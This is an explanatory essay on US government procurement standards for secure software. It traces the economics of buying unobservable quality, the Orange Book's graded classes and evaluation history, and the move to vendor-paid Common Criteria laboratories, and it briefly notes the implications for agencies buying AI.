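# Government Procurement Standards from the Orange Book to Secure-Software Attestation, and What They Imply for Buying AI

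## How a government buyer can ask for secure software

Government procurement standards for software require a vendor to show something about its product, or about how it makes the product, before an agency pays. The United States government has set such standards for computer security since 1983, when the Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of graded criteria for secure computer systems. Later programs covered commercial products, cloud services, how vendors write code, the components in that code, and defense contractors' networks. Federal agencies now also include conditions for AI models in contracts.

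Federal agencies spent over $750 billion on procurement contracts in fiscal 2024, about 60 percent of it through the Department of Defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts*. A customer of that size can usually get what it specifies, provided it can check what arrives. Security is much harder to check than a delivery of desks, and so is alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. These programs have therefore long tested whether a buyer can purchase a quality that it cannot easily observe.

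### Why security is hard to buy

The standard account of the problem is the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which describes a used-car market where owners know whether their car is good or a "lemon" and buyers do not. Good and bad cars then sell at the same price, which is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. In one version of the model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at exactly its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times as much, so every car ought to change hands, but none does. At any price p up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2. Buyers value that average car at only three quarters of p, so nobody buys.

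In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson applied Akerlof's argument to security products, with simpler numbers. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers start by offering the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars withdraw, buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000 with only lemons on sale. Now suppose the products are two firewalls, and only one vendor has spent a year removing flaws. The buyer sees two similar lists of functions and offers similar money for both, so the careful vendor cannot recover the cost of that year. In Akerlof's terms, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group, because it raises their average, and very little goes to the seller who paid for it.

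Software is arguably a worse case than cars. A driver soon finds out about a bad car, whereas a customer can run a flawed program for years and not discover the flaw until someone attacks it. An agency that tries a product for a month and finds nothing wrong has also learned very little. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds 100,000 by Anderson's count, but has only a 10 percent chance of having found the attacker's bug. The hours given actually imply 10,000 bugs and a 1 percent chance, which is worse for the defender.

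Incentives on both sides add to this. The first copy of a program is expensive, the rest cost almost nothing, and early entrants often take the whole market, so Anderson considers it rational for a vendor to ship early and fix problems later. Buyers also have a reason not to examine products closely, because a manager who picks a well-known supplier is unlikely to lose their job over it, even if the product is poor.

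Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes the lemons-market diagnosis, arguing that such a market needs informed sellers and that security vendors know as little as their customers. The post calls the result a market for silver bullets. It cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. Those companies were users of security products, so the survey is weak evidence about what vendors know. The objection still matters for the design of a purchasing rule. If the vendor knows about flaws and keeps quiet, the buyer can demand a statement and punish a false one. If the vendor doesn't know either, someone has to look for the flaws, which costs much more.

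Agencies that buy AI are in a similar position. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024), which draws on interviews with experts inside and outside government, concludes that agencies lack the capacity to evaluate AI vendors properly and rely on the vendors themselves.

### Features and assurance

A buyer in this position tends to ask for security features, such as a login or an access control, because it can see them and try them out. Features are different from assurance, which is evidence that the product has the property the vendor claims for it. An agency that demands only features can end up with a login screen that is easy to get around.

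The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) explains that a system in the Orange Book's highest class, A1, has the same functions as a system in the class below it, B3. A buyer who pays more for an A1 system gets only better evidence that it can be trusted. To provide that evidence, the developer starts from a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification of the design, then uses verification techniques to give much stronger grounds for believing that the system correctly implements them.

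### Four things a buyer can demand

American programs have relied on four kinds of demand.

- An evaluated product. Someone other than the maker examines the product against written criteria, and a certification (a formal statement that it meets them) follows. For example, an agency buys an operating system only if evaluators have given it a certain Orange Book class.
- An authorized service. An official looks at the evidence about a service and accepts the risk of using it in government. A department might move its email to a cloud provider only after such an authorization; under FedRAMP, the federal program for cloud security, many agencies can draw on one review.
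- A signed attestation. The vendor signs a statement that it follows stated practices. The example here is a federal form on which software producers declare that they follow secure development practices.
- A disclosure. The vendor hands over information and leaves the buyer to draw conclusions. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, is of this kind. When a flaw turns up in a common component, an agency with such lists can look up which of its programs contain it.

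The demands differ most in who does the checking. In an evaluation, an outsider examines the product, which is slow and costs money. In an authorization, a named official accepts a risk, which is different from finding that the service is secure. Attestation is cheap and concerns the vendor's process more than the product. Its force comes from the penalty for lying, chiefly under the False Claims Act, which makes contractors liable for knowingly false claims for government money. It can't reveal a flaw that the vendor has never noticed, so the objection about ignorant sellers applies most to attestation. A disclosure includes no claim about quality and is useful only if someone at the agency reads it.

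### How a demand becomes binding

A demand for secure software usually starts at a higher level of government than the individual contract. Congress can pass a statute, the president can sign an executive order, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, can send agencies a memorandum. Most executive-branch purchases also follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a common rulebook that took effect in 1984. Agencies add their own supplements to the FAR, and the Defense Department's is the best known.

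The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) applies to agencies, while the contract binds the contractor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2025). To bind a vendor, a security rule therefore has to become a clause in a contract. If a contracting officer leaves out a required clause, courts will sometimes treat it as part of the contract anyway, provided that it reflects a deeply ingrained strand of procurement policy. A new clause generally applies only to new contracts, and it applies to subcontractors only where the main contract requires the contractor to pass it down.

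The instruments differ in speed and in how long they last. Amending the FAR normally requires publishing a proposal and taking comments for at least 30 days, and the whole process takes months to years. An executive order can move much faster. In March 2026, President Trump gave agencies 30 days to add a clause on contractors' diversity programs to their contracts. Arnold & Porter's *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities* (2026) points out that the order is open to challenge in court because it rests on a 1949 federal property and procurement statute whose scope is unsettled. Congress can also block a requirement that a president wants to impose. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* describes how Congress, expecting an order that would require contractors to disclose political contributions,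 barred defense agencies from asking for them.

The attestation form shows how easily a memorandum can be rescinded. President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity in May 2021, OMB followed with a memorandum in September 2022, and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote the form on OMB's instruction, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*. In January 2026 OMB's new director, Russell Vought, rescinded the 2022 memorandum in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) and let each agency decide whether to use the form or ask for an SBOM. The new memorandum did this in four paragraphs, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

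A requirement can also remain in the rules but go unenforced in a particular purchase. A waiver releases the agency from its duty to ask for it, and the vendor then signs a contract that omits it. The FAR's equivalent of a waiver is a deviation. An individual deviation covers a single contract; an agency head generally approves it, and the contracting officer records the reason. A class deviation covers many contracts. When a new contractor database performed badly, the Defense Department used a class deviation to let contractors register by other means, then withdrew it after the repairs.

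Agencies have lately made much heavier use of class deviations. The FAR Council, the interagency body that maintains the FAR, is rewriting the whole regulation to remove text that is neither required by statute nor essential to sound procurement. Agencies first adopted the new text through class deviations, and formal rulemaking followed. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) lists proposed rules for 20 parts of the FAR on June 23, 2026 and for 16 more on September 18, with a final set to follow. A security requirement mandated by statute should be more likely to survive such a rewrite than one based only on policy.

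### When compliance pays

Whether vendors go along with a demand depends mostly on arithmetic, and a small example shows how. All the numbers in it are invented.

A software company earns a profit of 25 cents on each dollar of sales, before compliance costs. Its sales to federal agencies are $40 million a year, which bring in $10 million of profit, and its sales to private customers are far larger. A new federal requirement costs the company $6 million a year in staff, documents and outside reviewers. That cost is fixed, whether the company sells one copy or a million.

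The company has three choices. It can make its one product compliant for all customers, which slows releases and loses some private sales. It can build a separate government edition and leave the main product alone, which costs another $3 million a year. Or it can give up the federal market. The table gives the yearly profit that remains from federal business after these costs, in millions of dollars.

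| Case (invented numbers) | Comply for all customers | Separate government edition | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal sales of 40; slower releases cost 1 in private profit | 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 | 10 − 6 − 3 = 1 | 0 | Comply for all |
| Federal sales of 40; slower releases cost 5 in private profit | 10 − 6 − 5 = −1 | 10 − 6 − 3 = 1 | 0 | Separate edition |
| Federal sales of 20; slower releases cost 1 in private profit | 5 − 6 − 1 = −2 | 5 − 6 − 3 = −4 | 0 | Leave |

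The company stays if its federal profit exceeds the compliance cost plus either the lost private profit or the cost of a second edition, whichever is cheaper. In the first case it breaks even at federal sales of $28 million, since its profit is a quarter of that, or $7 million. In the second it needs $36 million. Because the main cost is fixed, the rule burdens small vendors most, and a buyer that wants to keep them has to pay for it. The company in the third case is $2 million short, so it would need to raise its federal prices by 10 percent without losing a sale.

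Waivers can also weaken the incentive to comply. In the first case, a company keeps $3 million if it complies, but the full $10 million if it ignores the rule and gets a waiver. If it thinks the chance of a waiver is above 30 percent, it would expect to make more on average by waiting for one.

Private customers can make compliance profitable. Suppose that in the third case they come to value the certificate, and it brings in $2 million of extra private profit where slower releases had cost $1 million. The company then gains $1 million by complying, so it stays. Hopes that federal purchasing will improve software for everyone depend on this kind of effect.

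### Whether public buying moves private markets

Good evidence for such an effect comes from construction. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a private certification scheme that awards points for design and performance. They tested whether private developers in those cities also adopted LEED, though the rules did not require them to.

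Simcoe and Toffel used data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008 to match 26 cities that had adopted such a rule with 180 that had not. They matched the cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a stand-in for green tastes. Cities with a rule had about 2.1 more private LEED registrations a year, an increase that Simcoe and Toffel put at 30 percent. Neighboring cities with no rule of their own registered about 12 percent more than their own matched controls. The neighbors' increase is hard to explain by favors from a city's permit office, or by a green-minded city both passing the rule and building green. In a stricter test that followed each city before and after adoption, the estimate for the adopting cities was still positive but no longer statistically significant, while the estimate for the neighbors held up.

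Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock in which architects and contractors would not train in LEED without customers, while developers were waiting for trained people before committing to it. The city's own buildings created the first demand. Consistent with this explanation, more building professionals obtained LEED accreditation in and around the adopting cities. They also found no sign that the effect was larger in greener cities, as would be expected if the rules had mainly spread awareness of the standard.

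Software differs from buildings in ways that should lower expectations. Government accounts for about a quarter of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, LEED was just emerging as the leading standard, and owners of certified buildings could charge rents 3 to 5 percent higher. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result to mature markets where government is a small customer. They also suggest that a sharp threshold may lead suppliers to aim just above it, including some who would otherwise have done better. The National Research Council had made a similar complaint about the Orange Book, whose evaluators gave no credit for security beyond the written criteria. The LEED study also counted registrations, which are declarations that a developer intends to certify a building, and did not measure whether the buildings used less energy.

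## The Orange Book: graded criteria and government evaluators

The government itself evaluated products against the Orange Book. A center inside the National Security Agency (NSA) examined commercial operating systems, charged the vendors nothing, and published a list of those that passed. The criteria came out of a 1960s military problem that most later buyers of evaluated products did not have.

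### Secrets on a shared computer

Early defense computers ran one job at a time in a locked room, so guards and background checks could protect the data. Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, let several people use one machine at once from terminals in different buildings. Their programs and data shared the same memory, and only the operating system kept them apart.

MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe a defense contractor that proposed, around 1967, to sell commercial customers time on a mainframe it also used for a classified aircraft project. The Defense Department realized it had no policy for this. That October, the Defense Science Board set up a task force under Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation. Its classified report of February 1970, now known as the Ware Report, concluded that the technology of the day could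 not protect secrets on a machine open to users without clearances. Ordinary commercial software could not provide that protection either, because its makers had not designed it with security controls.

The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly carried unclassified cargo and passengers, but occasionally flew classified missions with the same aircraft and crews. It wanted one computer system for both, open to staff without clearances. According to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, the Ware Report in effect ruled that out.

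Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a doctorate in computer science, thought Ware's task force had listed problems but offered almost no solutions. In 1972 he commissioned another panel, under the consultant James Anderson. The Anderson Report, finished that October, estimated that the lack of secure shared systems cost the Air Force $100 million a year, and proposed an $8 million research program. The panel noted that testers had succeeded every time they tried to get around an existing system's controls.

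Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that a new team of testers could generally break into a system within a couple of weeks, even after its makers had corrected every known flaw. Schaefer worked for a contractor that ran such tests and later became chief scientist of the NSA center.

### The reference monitor

The Anderson panel proposed a design called the reference monitor, in which a single mechanism checks every attempt by a program to reach data and allows or refuses it according to a policy. The panel required that every access go through the mechanism, that no program be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely.

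When a user's program asks to open a file, the monitor checks what the user may see and how sensitive the file is, then allows or blocks the request. The check is worthless if the program can reach the disk without going through it or can edit the list of permissions. If the mechanism runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of code, nobody can rule out either flaw.

The software that does this job is a security kernel. An early demonstration kernel had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. This was attractive to a buyer because, if security depends only on the kernel, an evaluator can ignore the rest of the system, even if an enemy wrote it.

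A reference monitor also needs a policy to enforce. Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who may read it. Under mandatory access control, the system compares the label on the file with the user's clearance, and the owner cannot override the result.

The standard mathematical version of the mandatory policy came from David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula at MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor for the Air Force. Simplified, and with L(x) for the security level of x, it has two rules:

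- No read up: a user or program s may read an object o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- No write down: a program that can read an object a while it writes to an object b must have L(b) ≥ L(a).

The second rule guards against the Trojan horse, a useful program with a hidden function. Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance runs a text editor that someone has tampered with. Under discretionary control, the editor has all the analyst's rights, so it can quietly copy a Top Secret file into one that anybody can read. The second rule blocks such copying for every program and user.

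Bell and LaPadula also proved that if a system starts out secure in this sense and each permitted step obeys the rules, it stays secure, so a designer only has to check single steps. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory objected with an imaginary "System Z", which answers any request by downgrading every user and file to the lowest level. McLean argued that System Z satisfies the theorem, although nobody would call it secure. Whether this refutes the model is disputed, but it shows buyers that a proof covers only the definition of security that someone wrote down.

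Real systems also needed exceptions. A program that manages a shared printer has to read Top Secret files and still send unclassified ones to the unclassified queue, so designers had to let it break the second rule and trust it not to mix them. Programs could also leak data through covert channels. For example, a program that has read secret data can lock an unclassified file or leave it unlocked, and a second program receives one bit each time it tries to write to that file. Designers found they could slow these channels but not remove them all.

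### From building systems to evaluating them

The Anderson panel assumed that the government would finish the research, write a specification and hire a contractor to build the result. Lipner, who sat on the panel, now finds it surprising that its report did not discuss the commercial computer industry, for which the government was one customer among many. Even so, the government followed the panel's approach for most of the 1970s. The Air Force began to rebuild Multics, a time-sharing system designed with security in mind, around a security kernel, but cancelled the project in 1976, partly because some senior officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, was soon funding at least four other secure systems, all built by government contractors.

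Stephen Walker, who had run ARPA's computer security research and moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, changed the strategy so that the government would publish criteria, vendors would meet them in products made for the general market, and a government agency would check the results. Lipner could not establish exactly where the idea came from. According to Schaefer, one motive was the cost of special-purpose systems, which became harder to maintain as manufacturers dropped the hardware and developers moved on. Vendors disliked the new plan less than the idea of building to government specifications.

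Walker wanted to put the evaluators in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. When he explained this to the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, in August 1980, Inman pounded his desk and threatened to go to the president to stop it. They settled on a separate center within the NSA, which opened in 1981 with Schell as deputy director and later became the National Computer Security Center.

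The group drafting the criteria first had to decide how to organize the requirements. Some at MITRE wanted developers to pick the requirements that suited each application. Schell argued for a few strictly ordered classes, each including everything in the class below. He said procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but are not equipped to compare competing technical designs. With ordered classes, they could look up the class they needed and buy any product rated at or above it. The group adopted Schell's approach and labeled the classes like bond ratings, partly so that nobody could later add a weaker class at the bottom of a division.

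The first public draft, in May 1982, had 43 pages and drew enough comments to fill file drawers. The final version, in August 1983, had 117 pages and an orange cover. No procurement officers or contract lawyers had reviewed it, although Schell had designed the graded criteria for procurement officers, and Schaefer later regretted the omission. The document became a Defense Department standard in December 1985. By then the center had found mistakes in the text but left them uncorrected because its managers feared that any change would reopen negotiations with the armed services.

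### What each class added

The table follows the National Research Council's summary of the classes. The last column lists examples from the May 1982 draft. Later drafts omitted these examples.

| Class | What it adds to the class below | Example in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for products that fail every higher class | None |
| C1 | Separation of users from each other's data; discretionary access control | Unix |
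| C2 | Individual logins, audit records of what each user did, finer control over access | RACF and ACF2, add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Labels on data and mandatory access control over a defined set of users and files | An older operating system with labels added |
| B2 | Mandatory control over everything in the system, a formal policy model, attention to covert channels | The commercial version of Multics, with tighter control of covert channels |
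| B3 | A full reference monitor, with all code not needed for security kept out of it | The Multics redesign that the Air Force had cancelled |
| A1 | No new functions; a formal specification of the design and a verified match with the policy model | SCOMP, a Honeywell system, and three other projects |

Even at A1, the developer had to verify only the design and did not have to prove that the code matched it. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who built one of the leading theorem provers, called this a travesty of mathematical proof. They argued that a program with a verified design deserves no trust until someone shows that the running code implements it. Peter Neumann, who had led work on a provably secure system at SRI International, defended the choice. He argued that a proof about the code was irrelevant if the specification was wrong, so it made sense to look for design flaws first.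 A vendor would also be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone had proved a whole system correct.

The verification methods of the time left little choice. On one successful project, specialists verified between two and six lines of code per working day. Fewer than 200 people could do this work. SCOMP's kernel had about 10,000 lines, which would have taken one specialist roughly 7 to 20 years at that rate.

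The center expected vendors to move up through the ratings. They would get existing products through C2 quickly, then add labels to reach B1, which the staff nicknamed "mandatory access control with training wheels." The real work would come at B2 and above, where the center expected there to be customers.

### Inside an evaluation

A vendor submitted a product for a particular class. A team of government employees and staff from nonprofit contractors such as MITRE then studied the design and compared it with every requirement of that class. When the meaning of a requirement was unclear, the team asked for an official interpretation. The team then wrote a report, and the center awarded a rating that applied to one version of the product. The product then went on the Evaluated Products List, which vendors could cite in advertising and procurement officers could cite in specifications.

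IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled who could open which files on a mainframe, was the draft's example of a C2 product. But in 1984, in one of its first evaluations, the center rated RACF only C1. Lipner found no document that explains why, but remembers that discussion at the time centered on object reuse. When a user deletes a file, an operating system may just mark the space as free, and the next user given that space can read what is left there. C2 required the system to prevent this. IBM's engineers thought the control would slow the machine too much. A competitor, ACF2, included it and received C2 at about the same time.

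Schaefer, who handed IBM the certificate, says instead that IBM knew its customers wanted to be able to improve performance by switching off the audit records, which C2 required. The two accounts conflict on which control was missing, though both may be partly right. In both, IBM put its customers' performance ahead of the higher rating. A product had to meet every requirement of a class to receive that rating, so one gap kept IBM's product at C1, a rating no other product ever received.

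The wording of the criteria also caused trouble. The authors had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary that the evaluators and vendors did not. For example, C2 required access control over "named objects", but it was unclear whether a channel through which two programs exchange messages counted as one. It was also unclear whether the audit rules covered operators who worked in the machine room and could walk off with a tape. When evaluators asked the authors what a phrase meant, the authors often disagreed with each other.

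The center ran an online forum for such questions, where evaluators and vendors posted more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. In a 1988 entry, one writer defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluation community felt might be relevant to security. Official interpretations took weeks, months or sometimes years, and the center treated them like case law. They nearly always added a requirement, an effect that insiders called criteria creep. While a vendor waited to make a basic design decision that would be very expensive to reverse, any advice the evaluation team gave might be contradicted by a later ruling.

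Vendors of unusual products had the most trouble with evaluation. Lipner cites a former vendor employee whose company controlled access in an unconventional way that met the written requirement. The evaluators still made the company build a tool that reported access rights in a form they could understand.

Vendors and evaluators also quarreled over documentation. At C2 and B1 the criteria required a user's guide, an administrator's manual, test records and a fairly thin description of the design. By the mid-1980s evaluators were also demanding full design documents, saying they couldn't understand the systems without them. Vendors hired people to write these documents, which their own developers did not use. The demand was reasonable, since an outsider can hardly judge a system that nobody has described, but it also shows that evaluation had not removed the gap in knowledge between buyer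 and seller. Many evaluators were recent graduates, and vendors complained that they knew less than the developers whose work they were judging.

Evaluation was slow. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defense network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Some vendors abandoned products during evaluation because the hardware had become obsolete. Even when a product earned a rating, the rating usually applied to a version several maintenance releases behind the one on sale. The center later created a way to extend ratings to new releases, but during Schaefer's time there it could not agree on how to do this for products rated B2 or above.

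### Seventy-six evaluations in fifteen years

Lipner's table of results covers 1984 to 1998. In the version below, the figures up to 1990 come from Lipner's description of that period, and the later figures are the table's totals minus those earlier figures.

| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
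| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 20 | 56 | 76 |

These are counts of evaluations. There were fewer distinct products, because several vendors had new versions evaluated. Repeats account for part of the growth at B1 in particular. C2 and B1 together account for 60 of the 76 evaluations. Most evaluations at B2 and above finished after 1990, but they include repeats, such as new versions of SCOMP, and Lipner reports that no vendor was starting new work at those levels by then.

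The growth followed a change of aim. In 1987 a federal committee required every agency that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the center adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". This was a retreat from the original plan, which treated C2 as only a first step. The change did fill the list, but late, with 28 of the 76 evaluations falling in 1994 and 1995.

It worked because agencies had to do very little. Most vendors put their standard operating system through C2 evaluation, so an agency that bought an ordinary commercial system would usually get an evaluated one without asking. In terms of the previous section's invented software company, C2 was cheap enough for a vendor to comply for all customers. Commercial buyers could tolerate logins and audit records, so vendors didn't need a separate government edition. At B2 or above, a vendor had to recover a system's cost largely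 from government sales.

Those sales did not come. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP, the first A1 system, and never broke even on it. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with a B3 rating, so Honeywell dropped the formal proofs. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a security company that Walker had founded.

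Government agencies did not apply their own standard reliably when they bought systems. An industry source told MacKenzie and Pottinger that agencies would issue requests for proposals with strong security requirements and then waive or weaken them. Other agencies asked for more than they needed, specifying A1 for closed sites where B1 would have been enough because almost every user was cleared for almost everything. At least one demanded an A2 product, a class that had been dropped from the final text as beyond the state of the art. When the Air Force asked for B2, a procurement officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive because Multics was the only B2 product on the list. Schaefer adds that the center could not persuade its own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any product on the list.

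Private customers had even less reason to buy. Companies have no clearances and few need labels, and banks worried more about someone altering a record than reading it. Labeled systems were also awkward to work with. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment, a military message system built on the Bell–LaPadula rules proved almost unusable.

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe the result as a vicious circle. Development and evaluation took so long that a high-security product was expensive and out of date by the time it reached the market. Buyers chose newer, cheaper alternatives, and low sales pushed the price of the secure product up further.

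### Digital's VAX security kernel

The best-documented casualty was a project that Digital Equipment Corporation, then a major computer maker, conceived in 1981 as an A1 system for its VAX computers. Its security kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a layer of software beneath ordinary operating systems that gives each what looks like its own computer.

Digital took the assurance requirements seriously. The team kept its development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, off the company network, so that nobody could plant a hidden entry point in the code. The finished kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, about 50 times the number of instructions in the demonstration kernel of the 1970s. The team never completed the formal specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines. Team members admitted that the proof work and the programming were never as closely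 linked as they had wanted.

A research prototype was running by 1984, and full external field tests began in late 1989. The tests went well and the developers were confident of an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled the project in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that cancelling was a better business decision than living with an unprofitable product.

By then the VAX model that the kernel ran on was slow and costly beside Digital's newer machines. The team had left out Ethernet support to save time, and potential customers complained. Many users had moved from shared computers to workstations, which made even a secure time-sharing system less interesting. American export controls on B3 and A1 systems would have hampered sales even to close NATO allies, so the government was restricting the market for products it wanted. Digital had plans to fix the technical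 gaps but did not believe sales would ever cover the cost of the work. Some developers disagreed and thought there were enough customers.

Assurance was a large part of the cost of such systems. On another project that aimed at A1, the Standard Mail Guard, formal assurance work added about 58 percent to the development cost of the security-critical software, according to time records from 1987 to 1992. In 1967 an NSA official, Bernard Peters, had told a conference that a properly designed secure core would probably cost at most 10 percent more than a minimally acceptable one. Peters was not thinking of formal proofs, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the planners of the 1970s had clearly started from optimistic estimates.

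### Three verdicts from insiders

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's negatives appear to outweigh its positives. The government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products, and neither commercial nor government buyers valued the changes the criteria demanded. Meanwhile, researchers and vendors spent years on mandatory security, formal models and excessive documentation, which he calls blind alleys. He credits the criteria with making vendors more aware of security and with setting a precedent for evaluating commercial products, which eventually led to international cooperation. Lipner was not a neutral observer, since he reviewed the Orange Book before publication, cancelled the VAX kernel, and later led Microsoft's program to improve security through the way developers work.

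Schell continued to defend high assurance. Schell (2001) argued that science already offered systems with verifiable protection, but that the field lacked the discipline and will to deploy them. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, wrote that Multics had been more secure than the systems of 2002, despite the holes testers found in it in the 1970s. Blakley and Cranor (2022), in *Episode 3*, the summary of a podcast interview with Schell, take a similar position. They accept that the attempt to create a market failed, but add that no later design principle has achieved similar levels of security.

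Much of this is compatible with Lipner's account. Schell mainly argues that vendors can build such systems, while Lipner mainly argues that too few customers will pay for them. Lipner has the stronger argument on the narrower question of procurement, because an agency that needs a computer this year cannot buy one that no vendor finds worth making. Schell could reply that the market was never fairly tested, because the government waived its own requirements, restricted exports and took five years to complete an evaluation.

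Schaefer puts most of the blame on that last point. He says the slow, overcautious process of evaluation and interpretation ended vendor participation, because no company could predict what a rating would cost or when it would arrive. He still thinks the seven all-or-nothing classes were right, and better than the menus that came later. His own examples somewhat weaken this view. An IBM-based system called KVM/370 met the architecture and proof requirements of A1, but it fell short on individual access control because its kernel could not identify which person was using a virtual machine. Under the rules it would have received a D, the same grade as a product with no security at all. Schaefer concedes that the Orange Book should have stated which requirements mattered most.

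Slow evaluators cannot explain everything, though. Honeywell already had its A1 rating when its staff estimated the extra market at 5 percent, and Digital's doubts were about customers, exports and aging hardware.

### Did C2 raise the floor?

The best case for the Orange Book rests on its lower classes. Most major vendors sought C2 ratings, and the features C2 required, such as individual logins, file permissions and audit records, are common today. Lipner thinks the program looks more successful if its aim was to get such controls into ordinary products. He leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

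There is reason to think that many would have. RACF, ACF2 and a third add-on, Top Secret, were on sale before the Orange Book existed, and Schell listed them as C2 candidates in 1982. Some mainframe customers were evidently already paying for this kind of control. MacKenzie and Pottinger also report that users outside the military wanted roughly the functions of the C classes and were not much concerned about their low assurance. If so, the criteria set a minimum close to what the market was moving toward.

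The RACF case suggests a smaller effect. Left to its own judgment, IBM had omitted or weakened a control because it hurt performance, while ACF2 met the requirement in full. A written standard can make a difference for controls like this, which reduce performance and which customers do not notice. It is hard to establish how often this happened, because most of the major American vendors sought C2, leaving no obvious comparison group like the one in the green-building study. A fair test would need data on when vendors with no government sales added the same features.

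The floor required security features more than assurance that they worked. In the summer of 1996, Microsoft's Windows NT had a C2 rating that applied only to a machine with no network connection and its floppy drives disabled, which is not how most customers used it. By the late 1990s, independent researchers were regularly finding security holes in commercial products, and evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. This was also true of products evaluated under the Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book. In 2014, the scheme's American branch decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

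## Common Criteria: vendor-paid laboratories and mutual recognition

The Common Criteria moved evaluation from government staff to commercial laboratories. The vendor picks and pays a laboratory. A government body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which other member countries accept. Vendors no longer had to wait for a team from the NSA, and they gained much more say over what the evaluators looked at.

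### Why the national schemes merged

The NSA's center had evaluated only American vendors' products. According to Lipner, other countries responded with their own schemes, and many of them agreed on shared criteria called ITSEC. A company that wanted to sell to governments on both sides of the Atlantic then needed two evaluations of the same product, one by the NSA and one in Europe.

Work on a joint standard began in 1993. According to the *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings*, the board in charge had to align four sets of criteria: the Orange Book, a draft American successor to it, ITSEC, and Canada's criteria. In October 1998 the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom signed an arrangement to recognize each other's certificates. By February 2006 it had 22 members. Nine issued certificates and the rest only accepted them.

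Mutual recognition lets a vendor spread the fixed cost of certification over more sales. The hypothetical company in the first section left the federal market because complying would have meant losing $2 million a year on federal sales of $20 million. If the same certificate also brought in $20 million of sales to foreign governments at the same profit margin, the company would make $3 million a year and stay. Private customers did not help spread the cost at first. Rothke (2001), in *The Orange Book Is Dead, Long Live the Common Criteria?*, observed that corporate America was ignoring the Common Criteria as it had ignored the Orange Book.

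### Profiles, targets and levels

The Common Criteria separates the functions a product must have from the evidence its maker must supply, whereas an Orange Book class fixed both.

- A protection profile is a set of security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls or operating systems. A government agency or another group of users typically writes it.
- A security target is the vendor's own document about one product. It describes the security functions the vendor claims, the boundary of what the laboratory will examine, and the environment in which customers are supposed to run the product. Every evaluation needs one. In the original scheme, the vendor could base it on a protection profile but did not have to.
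- An evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, indicates how much analysis and testing the evaluators did.

The table condenses the description of the levels in *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The counts are from Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), which lists 186 products validated in the American scheme.

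| Level | What evaluators examine | Products in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functions, tested against a specification | 5 |
| EAL2 | Structure; low to moderate assurance | 90 |
| EAL3 | Development method; some of the vendor's tests repeated, and evidence that the vendor looked for obvious vulnerabilities | 33 |
| EAL4 | Method and design; an independent search for obvious vulnerabilities | 53 |
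| EAL5 | Semiformal design; resistance to attackers of moderate ability | 3 |
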